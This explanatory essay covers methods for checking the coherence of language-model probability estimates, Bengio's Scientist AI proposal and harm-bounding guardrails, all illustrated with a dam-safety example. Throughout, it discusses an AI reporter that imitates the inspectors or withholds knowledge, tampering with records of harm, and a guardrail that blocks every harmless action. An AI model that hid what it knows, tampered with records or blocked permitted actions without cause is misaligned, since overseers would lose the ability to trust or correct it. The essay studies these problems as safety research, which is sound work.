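*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses one number to measure how badly a whole set of answers breaks the rules of probability. The number is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked for an arbitrageur who can bet for or against any event at the odds implied by the model's probabilities. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, the arbitrageur can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

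Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.06 to hidden weakness and 0.01 to visible cracks, but 0.10 to "the wall is weak". The arbitrageur buys bets on the two parts and sells a bet on the whole, each paying a third of a dollar if its event happens. The bets on the parts cost 0.07/3 dollars, and selling the bet on the whole brings in 0.10/3 dollars. If the wall is weak, one of the bets on the parts pays exactly what the arbitrageur owes on the whole. If it isn't, nobody pays anything. The profit is 0.03/3 dollars, or one cent, either way.

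The profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any single answer. Here, raising both parts by 0.01 and lowering the whole by 0.01 is enough, because 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. So whatever coherent estimates the AI may have, at least one of its three answers must differ from them by at least one percentage point.

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 language models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate,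 with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In further experiments with gpt-oss-120b, coherence fell and profits rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Profits also rose, in some cases about tenfold, when the researchers added an irrelevant note from the user. In one of the worst notes, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. An owner who mentions a guess while asking about a dam may therefore get less consistent answers.

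The same check also worked for returns two, five and ten years in the future, which nobody can know yet. Its main advantage for questions about unprecedented risks is that it doesn't require known outcomes. But errors about rare events produce very little guaranteed profit. If an AI gives a hazard a probability of 0.001 and gives its two parts a total of 0.004, the guaranteed profit is only a tenth of a cent, even though the total is four times the hazard's probability. Log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are more sensitive to such errors. The gap between 0.001 and 0.004 is about 1.4 in log-odds, the same as the gap between 50% and 80%.

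### Sums over hidden conditions

The law of total probability is the most useful check for translation because it compares a direct answer with one calculated from unobserved conditions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this check to seven current language models. Each problem gives the model a short set of records from which to infer something hidden, such as which fault a pump has or whether a news source is careful.

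In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Given their track records, the correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the correct overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate session, then compared its direct answer about the plant with the sum calculated from its other answers, a check that a model could pass even if all its numbers were wrong.

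Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. If the gap has variance σ² across wordings, the average of three gaps has a noise variance of σ²/3, and subtracting this from the average squared gap leaves the lasting inconsistency. The table gives both gaps in log-odds. The second can exceed the first because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large gaps.

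| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Cases in which the sum was closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 44% |

The first two models did well, with average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from random variation between wordings, while much of Gemini's stayed the same however Potash worded the question. The estimates of this lasting part of the gap are rough, and Opus's, for example, could be as large as 0.14.

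Breaking a question into parts and adding up the estimates did not generally improve the answer. The sum was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in only 39–49% of cases. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the sum was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. An owner who gets two different figures therefore has no general rule for choosing between them.

A large gap is still a useful warning. The direct answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the gap exceeded 0.5 than when it was at most 0.1. Potash points out that some of this difference is unavoidable, because two very different figures for the same event cannot both be close to the truth.

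The results don't transfer directly to the dam. Potash left out problems with answers below 0.1 or above 0.9, because those leave little room for a gap in percentage points, but most estimates of serious risks are below 0.1. Potash also chose the hidden conditions, all of which were ordinary human categories.

### Asking again and asking together

The owner can ask each question many times and average the answers, but this reduces only the inconsistencies caused by noise. It would help with a model like GLM but much less with one like Gemini. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged five answers from gpt-oss-120b, the guaranteed profit fell only slightly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical all five times.

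Another method, which uses fewer resources, is to ask for several estimates in one reply. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In one case, a model was given a description of a keen hiker and birdwatcher and estimated the probability that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights, the model gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

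Asking a model for several estimates instead of one often made its answers worse. On problems that Bayes' rule can solve, four models had an average error of 5.1 percentage points with a single estimate, 7.8 with several and 10.5 with several weighted estimates. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8 points. On other problems, which described the same facts in positive or negative terms, weighted estimates had a smaller error than single ones, mainly because of one model. Several estimates in one reply are not independent, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

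Asking related questions together makes the answers more coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one request, the guaranteed profit nearly vanished. Jhang compared the probability of a combination, such as being a truck driver and a birdwatcher, with the probability of one of its parts. In four of the model set-ups, asking the questions in separate calls instead of the same one raised the combination's probability relative to the part's by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

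A model that sees all the questions at once can make its figures add up by arithmetic. An owner who only wants consistent figures could therefore ask for them all together, but asking in separate sessions is a better way to find out whether the answers come from one underlying estimate. The owner should also record the original total before rescaling a set of probabilities to add up to 1, because rescaling can make the figures more accurate but removes the evidence that they disagreed.

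### Asking about the dam in two ways

When the AI's categories may differ from people's, the owner can let the AI choose the hidden conditions. This two-way test extends Potash's method, and none of the four studies tried it.

1. Write a precise event in human terms, such as "the dam could not hold an ordinary flood on 31 December", and define an ordinary flood.
2. Ask for its probability directly.
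3. In a new session that doesn't mention the event, ask the AI to divide the dam's possible conditions on that date into the classes it finds most useful for forecasting. The classes must exclude one another and include one for "anything else".
4. In further separate sessions, ask for the probability of each class and for the probability of the event within each class.
5. Multiply and add these figures without the AI's help, then compare the total with the direct answer in log-odds.

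Suppose the direct answer is 0.04 and the other answers are as follows.

| Class proposed by the AI | Probability | Probability that the dam could not hold an ordinary flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and reservoir close to their design condition | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall weakened inside, gauges normal | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Wall weakened, cracks visible | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reservoir silted up | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
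| Anything else | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.10 |

The gap between 0.04 and 0.10 is about 1 in log-odds. It may come from hidden weakness, since the table gives that class a probability of exactly 0.06. The direct answer of 0.04 cannot have included the class, because a category cannot be less probable than one of its parts. Perhaps the AI applies the owner's phrase to silt and visible cracks but not to hidden damage. The owner can now ask engineers specifically about hidden weakness.

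The second route still involves translation, because the AI must connect each of its classes with the human event. But it replaces one large translation with several small ones that people may be able to check. An engineer would object if the AI claimed that a wall weakened inside would certainly hold, but couldn't check a similar claim about a class described in terms no engineer understood. The owner should report how much probability the AI gives to such classes and to "anything else", because the sum is only as reliable as the answers about them.

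### Other explanations of a gap

A gap can have causes unrelated to ontology. The owner can repeat both routes in three wordings to rule out noise. Gaps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 would suggest a lasting inconsistency, while gaps of −0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 average only 0.1 and could easily be due to chance.

A more systematic effect of wording is harder to rule out, because the two routes may describe slightly different events. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Jev's answers to "not this label" and "one of the other two labels" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its average failure on negation, so part of that failure may reflect sensitivity to wording. The owner can estimate this effect by asking the direct question in two forms that engineers consider equivalent. If those two answers differ as much as the estimates from the two routes do, the gap between the routes is weak evidence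 about the AI's categories.

Arithmetic is easier to test, because the owner can give the AI a similar problem that states every number and see whether the gap disappears. On the simplest problems of this kind, all seven of Potash's models had average gaps of 0.055 or less. Some AI systems also avoid very low probabilities. Jev never gave a probability below 0.01 on a yes-or-no question. If such an AI proposed 20 remote hazards, they would add at least 0.20 to the total, even if all of them were practically impossible. Overlapping classes also inflate the total. For example, the AI might count a dam with a weak wall and a silted-up reservoir in two classes. The owner should check that the class probabilities add up to 1, although an overlap and an omission could cancel out.

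Listing the classes separately may also raise the total, as support theory predicts for people. To check, the owner can split a class in a way that adds no information, for example by dividing hidden weakness into cases that began on odd days of the month and cases that began on even days. If the two estimates add up to much more than 0.06, the AI is responding to the number of classes.

Finally, the AI may be just as inconsistent about things that people and AI describe in the same way. The owner could run the two-way test on a cellar that might flood because of a burst pipe, rising groundwater or a backed-up drain. If the gap is as large for the cellar as for the dam, it reflects the AI's general inconsistency. If the gap remains after all these controls and appears only for the dam, it would be some evidence of mismatched categories and a reason to investigate, but it would not measure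 the mismatch.

### Coherent answers without translation

The human simulator passes all of these checks. Its probability of 0.019 for "unsafe" is the sum over what the inspectors will see, 0.99 × 0.01 for normal gauges plus 0.01 × 0.95 for visible cracks, so asking about the two cases separately gives the same answer as asking directly. Its probability for "not unsafe" is 0.981, so the two probabilities sum to 1, and an arbitrageur could not make a guaranteed profit from these figures.

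Asking the simulator more questions would not expose it. Its answers are averages of the beliefs that people might come to hold. If each set of beliefs obeys the rules of probability, so does their average, however many events the owner asks about, as long as the simulator answers conditional questions from the same average. The owner would get coherent answers that left out almost all of the 0.06 probability the AI gives to hidden weakness.

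Real people's beliefs are less consistent than this, so a reporter that copied the probabilities people state might also copy their tendency to give totals that are too high over long lists. Such totals would be only weak evidence of imitation, because Jev had them without showing the other effect that support theory predicts. Even this evidence would be missing if the reporter copied a careful statistician.

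Mistranslations can be coherent too. The false dictionaries that gave 0.01 or 0.04 for "unsafe" pass every check if the reporter uses the same dictionary for all the questions. The two-way test found a problem with the 0.04 in the example only because the AI counted hidden weakness as dangerous in one session but not in another. Estimates can also be coherent without reflecting any knowledge of the case. As Li and colleagues note, a system that gave every label 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would pass all their checks and convey nothing about the text.

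Inconsistent estimates are more informative than consistent ones. If two ways of deriving the same probability give 0.04 and 0.10, the answers do not express a single estimate, and the owner should report both figures with the questions that produced them. If both give 0.10, the answers may come from a single estimate, but the owner still needs other evidence that the AI translated it correctly.

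The two-way test is most likely to catch a mixed reporter. When the owner asks whether the dam is "unsafe", such a reporter might imitate the inspectors and answer 0.019. If asked in technical terms whether the wall has weakened inside, it might translate and answer 0.06. The two answers can't both be right, because everyone agrees that a weakened wall is unsafe. They differ by about 1.2 in log-odds, more than three times the largest average gap in Potash's study, so the owner would have good reason to drill.

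## Building a predictor that reasons in human statements

Every method so far is an attempt to get an answer in human terms from a predictor that has its own categories. Developers could instead build a predictor whose variables are human statements, such as "the wall is weak on 31 December". The owner could then look up the probability of the statement they care about, and there would be less to translate.

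In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a design of this kind, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is pursuing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as honest prediction by a system without goals of its own. The proposal contains requirements, arguments and some proofs, but no experiments or finished algorithm.

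### Separating reports from facts

A step called contextualisation first turns each source in the training data into statements that are true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. Most text becomes a record of who wrote what, where and when. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. For example, the data record that the Flat Earth Society claims the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but the predictor treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, to which it can assign a very low probability.

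Suppose that, in the dam example, an inspector writes "no weakness" whenever the wall has no visible cracks. The statement "the inspector will write 'no weakness'" has a probability of 0.99, while "the wall is not weak" has a probability of 0.93. A human simulator does not distinguish between these statements. Scientist AI represents them as separate variables with different names, and the owner chooses which one to ask about.

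The data will contain many reports about walls and few direct measurements, so the predictor needs a way to learn about facts it never observes. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record shows somebody claiming X, the system include "X is true" among the latent variables it uses to explain the record.

Agreement between sources shows why such a variable is useful. Suppose two engineers independently drill into a wall that has a 7% chance of being weak, and each reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. A model with the variable "the wall is weak" gives both engineers writing "weak" a probability of 0.07 × 0.9² + 0.93 × 0.1² = 0.066. A model that treats the reports as unrelated gives each one a probability of 0.156, and both together only 0.024. The first model makes the agreement 2.7 times as likely, so training to explain the data favours it. Bengio and colleagues expect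 facts to dominate the predictor's explanations because one fact can explain what many people wrote in many places, whereas a model without facts must explain each report separately.

Moral claims and matters of taste appear in the data only as reports of what someone said. "Somebody said that torture is wrong" has a definite truth value even if philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" has one. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false, so a dam owner who asks whether the dam is "unsafe" must first define "unsafe" as a precise event.

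### The explainer and the predictor

A component called the explainer proposes latent statements relevant to a question. The predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them to answer. For the dam, the explainer might propose "the cement is reacting with the stone". If the predictor assigns this a probability of 0.1, and assigns a weak wall a probability of 0.52 if the statement is true and 0.02 if it is false, then the probability that the wall is weak is 0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.07. The system can average over several sets of statements, or the predictor can answer in one step without the explainer.

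The owner can read the proposed statements and see, for instance, that none mentions silt. Unlike the steps in a language model's written reasoning, these statements have probabilities that enter the calculation directly. The explainer only proposes the statements, and the predictor estimates how likely they are.

The predictor is a neural network trained to match the Bayesian posterior of an ideal reasoner. That reasoner would start with a prior over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and would give shorter programs more weight. It would then update on the whole dataset. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, because such rewards could teach it to choose answers that steer events.

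An honest forecast can change the risk it describes if someone acts on it. Suppose the owner repairs the dam only when the reported risk is above 5%, and the repair cuts the risk from 7% to 1%. Any report above 5% then makes the risk 1%, and any other report leaves it at 7%, so no report is correct once the owner has heard it. Bengio and colleagues would have the surrounding software choose the figure that comes closest to being correct. Here that is 5%, which is neither the risk with the repair nor the risk without it. The owner would do better to ask for the risk "if nobody repairs the dam", which is 7% whatever the system reports.

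### What the convergence results cover

The strongest result concerns observable statements whose truth follows from the observed data, such as a statement about the output of a long computation. With enough data and computing power, the predictor should sort these into "true", "false" and "unknown" as well as the ideal posterior does. The result applies to few statements about risk, because the data usually leave them uncertain.

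When a statement is uncertain, Bengio and colleagues use a statement about its posterior probability instead. People may never learn whether the wall is weak, but "given these data, the probability that the wall is weak is below 0.1" is a mathematical claim that somebody could in principle check. If the predictor's answers are known to be within 0.01 of the posterior, an answer of 0.07 means that the posterior is between 0.06 and 0.08. The same approach applies to things nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions.

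As training continues, the share of questions with confident errors also tends to zero for every error level ρ. An answer is a confident error at level ρ if it is below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. For example, when the posterior is 0.07, the human simulator's answer of 0.019 is a confident error at ρ = 0.05 but not at ρ = 0.1.

The proof of this last result is short, but it assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. That assumption is hard to satisfy because nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a model of the whole world. Even if it holds, the rare exceptions could include questions about dams with hidden weaknesses. The posterior can also be wrong about a dam if there is too little data, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a real dataset would contain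 enough information to assess every relevant hazard.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives practical and theoretical reasons to expect the design to fall short. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports a worry that frontier AI is advancing so fast that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that the new system need not cost more than current ones and that developers could build it in stages.

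### A cautious bound on harm

Once a predictor can estimate the probability of harm, developers can use it as a guardrail that blocks an action if the estimate is too high. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that safety tests before release are only spot checks, and that it would be better to evaluate each action when an AI proposes it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out what such a check could guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory of the world, exactly one of which is right. If nobody knows which one, averaging the members' estimates of harm could hide the only correct warning. Acting on the highest estimate would be safe, but it would let one eccentric member block everything. Their compromise is to act on the most cautious theory that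 is still plausible.

The variable H is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For each theory τ, h(τ) is the probability that H = 1 if the AI takes the proposed action, and P(τ) is the theory's posterior probability given the data so far. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product P(τ) × h(τ).

The first theorem makes three assumptions. First, the theories form a list, possibly infinite, on which no two make the same predictions about the data. Second, the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. Third, the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which the true theory describes. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the cautious theory's h is always at least as high as the true theory's from some point in the data onward.

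With enough data, the true theory's P becomes the largest on the list. The cautious theory's P is then no larger than the true theory's, but its product P × h is the largest, so its h must be at least as large as the true theory's.

Suppose an AI proposes to fill the dam's reservoir to the top, and harm means that the houses downstream flood. Three theories describe how the dam's type of concrete ages. Engineers then drill into other dams made of the same concrete and find that every wall is sound.

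| Theory | Share of walls that are weak | Probability of harm | Posterior before drilling | Posterior after 10 sound walls | Posterior after 20 sound walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the concrete lasts | 2% | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.866 | 0.939 |
| B: it weakens slowly | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| C: it weakens quickly | 30% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Cautious theory's probability of harm | | | 0.60 (C) | 0.10 (B) | 0.01 (A) |
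| Average over the theories | | | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

Before any drilling, the products are 0.007 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.030 for C, so C is the cautious theory. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would reject the action before drilling and after 10 sound walls, but accept it after 20. A guardrail that used the average would accept it after 10.

The owner can't work out from the theorem how much data is enough. If B is true, there is a 12% chance that the first 20 walls are all sound. The cautious estimate would then be 0.01 when the true probability of harm is 0.10.

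A second theorem removes this difficulty and doesn't need independent observations. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest h among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always kept and the estimate is never too low.

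In the dam example, every theory has a prior probability of at least 0.05, so α must be below 0.005 for δ = 0.1. With α = 0.004, the guardrail drops C after 10 sound walls but still keeps B after 20, so the estimate stays at 0.10 and the guardrail rejects the action. The guardrail would drop B only after 53 sound walls in a row. This protection depends on knowing how small the true theory's prior probability might be. That is easy with three theories, but on an infinite list the prior probabilities have no lower limit above zero.

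Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game where an agent chose among ten actions on each of up to 25 turns to earn rewards, but the game "exploded" if any single reward was too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories, so the game does not show a clear advantage for the cautious rule. The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

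*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, argues that checking whether the true theory is on the list requires already knowing that the system models the world well enough, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. It also argues that if the true theory is missing, there is "no approximately-correct fallback".

This description of the mathematics is slightly too harsh. With independent observations, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But the theory that best predicts the observations can be badly wrong about harm. None of the three theories above includes silt, and drilling into walls gives no information about it. Theory A could predict every drilling result correctly and still leave out the most likely cause of a flood. The Scientist AI proposal avoids short lists by allowing any causal model that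 can be written as a program, but this makes the posterior much harder to compute.

### Uncertainty about what counts as harm

The bound requires every theory to give harm a probability, but developers don't have to write down a definition of it. They need a process that produces data about harm, and how to build one is left to future work. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that the system keep several interpretations of a safety rule, each with its own probability, so that it never commits to a wrong one.

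They apply this idea to a case that resembles the choice between a translator and a human simulator. In one theory, H = 1 when harm has occurred, and in another, H = 1 when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes their relative probabilities. The first theorem excludes such pairs, but the second allows them. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories and use whichever gives the higher probability of harm. For the dam, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.01 if the word means "recorded as cracked" and 0.07 if it means "weak". The guardrail would use 0.07, even though nobody had worked out which reading was correct.

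Once a record is wrong, the data start to favour the theory about records, so the protection can wear off. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

The owner's doubt about silt works the same way. If both readings of "unsafe" are plausible, the cautious figure is 0.10, which suits deciding whether to open the valley to campers.

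A cautious guardrail can block harmless actions if one of the interpretations it considers is much too broad. Suppose the system also considers an interpretation on which every dam over 50 years old is unsafe. For an old dam, this interpretation gives a probability of 1, so the guardrail will block everything as long as the interpretation remains plausible. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful.

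### What fixes the meaning of an unobserved statement

In Scientist AI, "the wall is weak" is the name of a variable. The variable could still stand for something else, such as walls with visible cracks. Bengio and colleagues argue that its connections to the rest of the data fix its meaning. The variable has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and reports from many authors. The same words also name the fact and appear inside the reports, so a single shared meaning is the most compact way to represent both. A variable with a strange meaning might fit some records, but it would conflict with others or need a longer description.

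This argument is fairly convincing for the dam. Engineers often write that a wall was weak although it showed no cracks, which would be a contradiction if "weak" meant "visibly cracked". A reporter trained only on yes-or-no answers about familiar dams doesn't have to fit such sentences.

The argument is weaker for statements such as "people are still in control" or "humanity's potential is permanently lost". The proposal requires that a growing dataset eventually reveal everything about the causal model that observable facts could reveal. But if two readings of a statement fit all those facts equally well, only the prior can make one more probable than the other, and a prior that favours short programs may not favour the reading people intend. The natural latents theorem guarantees a shared meaning only for concepts that can be inferred from any of several separate parts of the observations.

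Bengio and colleagues want any remaining ambiguity to appear as uncertainty in the answer, and they assume that a well-trained predictor will never confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data rule it out. But as in the silt example, an average over readings may be correct under none of them. Averaging also weakens warnings. If harm is certain under a reading with a weight of 1%, that reading adds only one percentage point to the estimate, whereas the cautious bound would be 1 if it kept that reading.

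A misread word is also a problem for the proposal's main safety argument. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be extremely rare, because causing serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

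But a predictor that had learned the wrong meaning of "harm" could make all 10,000 mistakes for one reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error would have to be rare among predictors with similar training scores, and that nothing in training rewards it for being dangerous. The second claim seems right, but the first needs evidence, because wrong meanings that match familiar cases may be quite common. They also suggest useful tests, such as checking that the predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody wrote X". An owner could also check that it distinguishes "the wall is weak" from "the wall is visibly cracked".

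### Concepts the statements do not express

The predictor's inputs and outputs are statements, but a neural network computes the probabilities in between. The network's internal quantities need not match any statement, so the ontology problem remains inside the network. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a network could have beliefs that no statement expresses, and that their design only partly solves ELK.

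This does little harm if the hidden concept affects the answers as it should, as with the chemical process unknown to engineers. It is more dangerous if the network uses the concept to forecast the gauges but not to answer questions about the wall.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalises inconsistent answers. Suppose the network correctly forecasts a 4% chance that the gauges will jump next spring, and estimates the probability of a jump as 0.5 if the wall is weak and 0.005 if it isn't. The probability that the wall is weak must then be about 0.07, because 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.005 × 0.93 is about 0.04. An answer of 0.019 would imply only a 1.4% chance of a jump, and training could detect the conflict with the 4% forecast.

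However, the network can restore consistency by changing a different answer. If it gives a probability of 0.031 that the gauges jump when the wall isn't weak, then 0.019 fits the 4% forecast as well. Ruling this out requires data on how often the gauges jump at dams with sound walls, which again requires drilling. Consistency therefore extends the benefit of such measurements to many related questions, but the measurements are still needed.

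According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the intended guarantee is that the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". That would be enough for a guardrail if the system withheld knowledge only by giving uncertain answers, since an uncertain answer about harm can block an action. But the system would also be withholding knowledge if it answered 0.019 when asked about a dam with a 7% risk, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would then allow the action.

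### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues proved that training cannot guarantee honesty if it gives the same score to an honest agent and one that predicts its evaluator's verdicts. Although the theorem is about agents, the same problem can arise for Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals, because two systems can earn the same score whether or not either has goals. For example, a network without goals that is trained to match inspectors' labels could learn to predict what the inspectors will say.

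A better reason to think the theorem doesn't apply is that the design changes what earns a good score. The predictor has to explain inspectors' verdicts as evidence, so treating their predictable mistakes as facts doesn't improve its score. The proposal also requires an objective with a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior. If training reached this solution, it would produce the posterior rather than a system that imitates inspectors.

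That requirement describes an ideal objective, but developers can only use scores they can compute. In the gauge example, without data from drilled dams, the predictor that answers 0.07 and the one that answers 0.019 forecast the gauges equally well and are both consistent. Training again won't favour either one unless the prior does. Careless preparation of the data could even favour the wrong predictor. If contextualisation labelled an inspector's verdict as a direct measurement of the wall, the data would record as fact that a wall with a hidden weakness was sound, and the predictor would learn the inspector's mistake as the truth about the dam.
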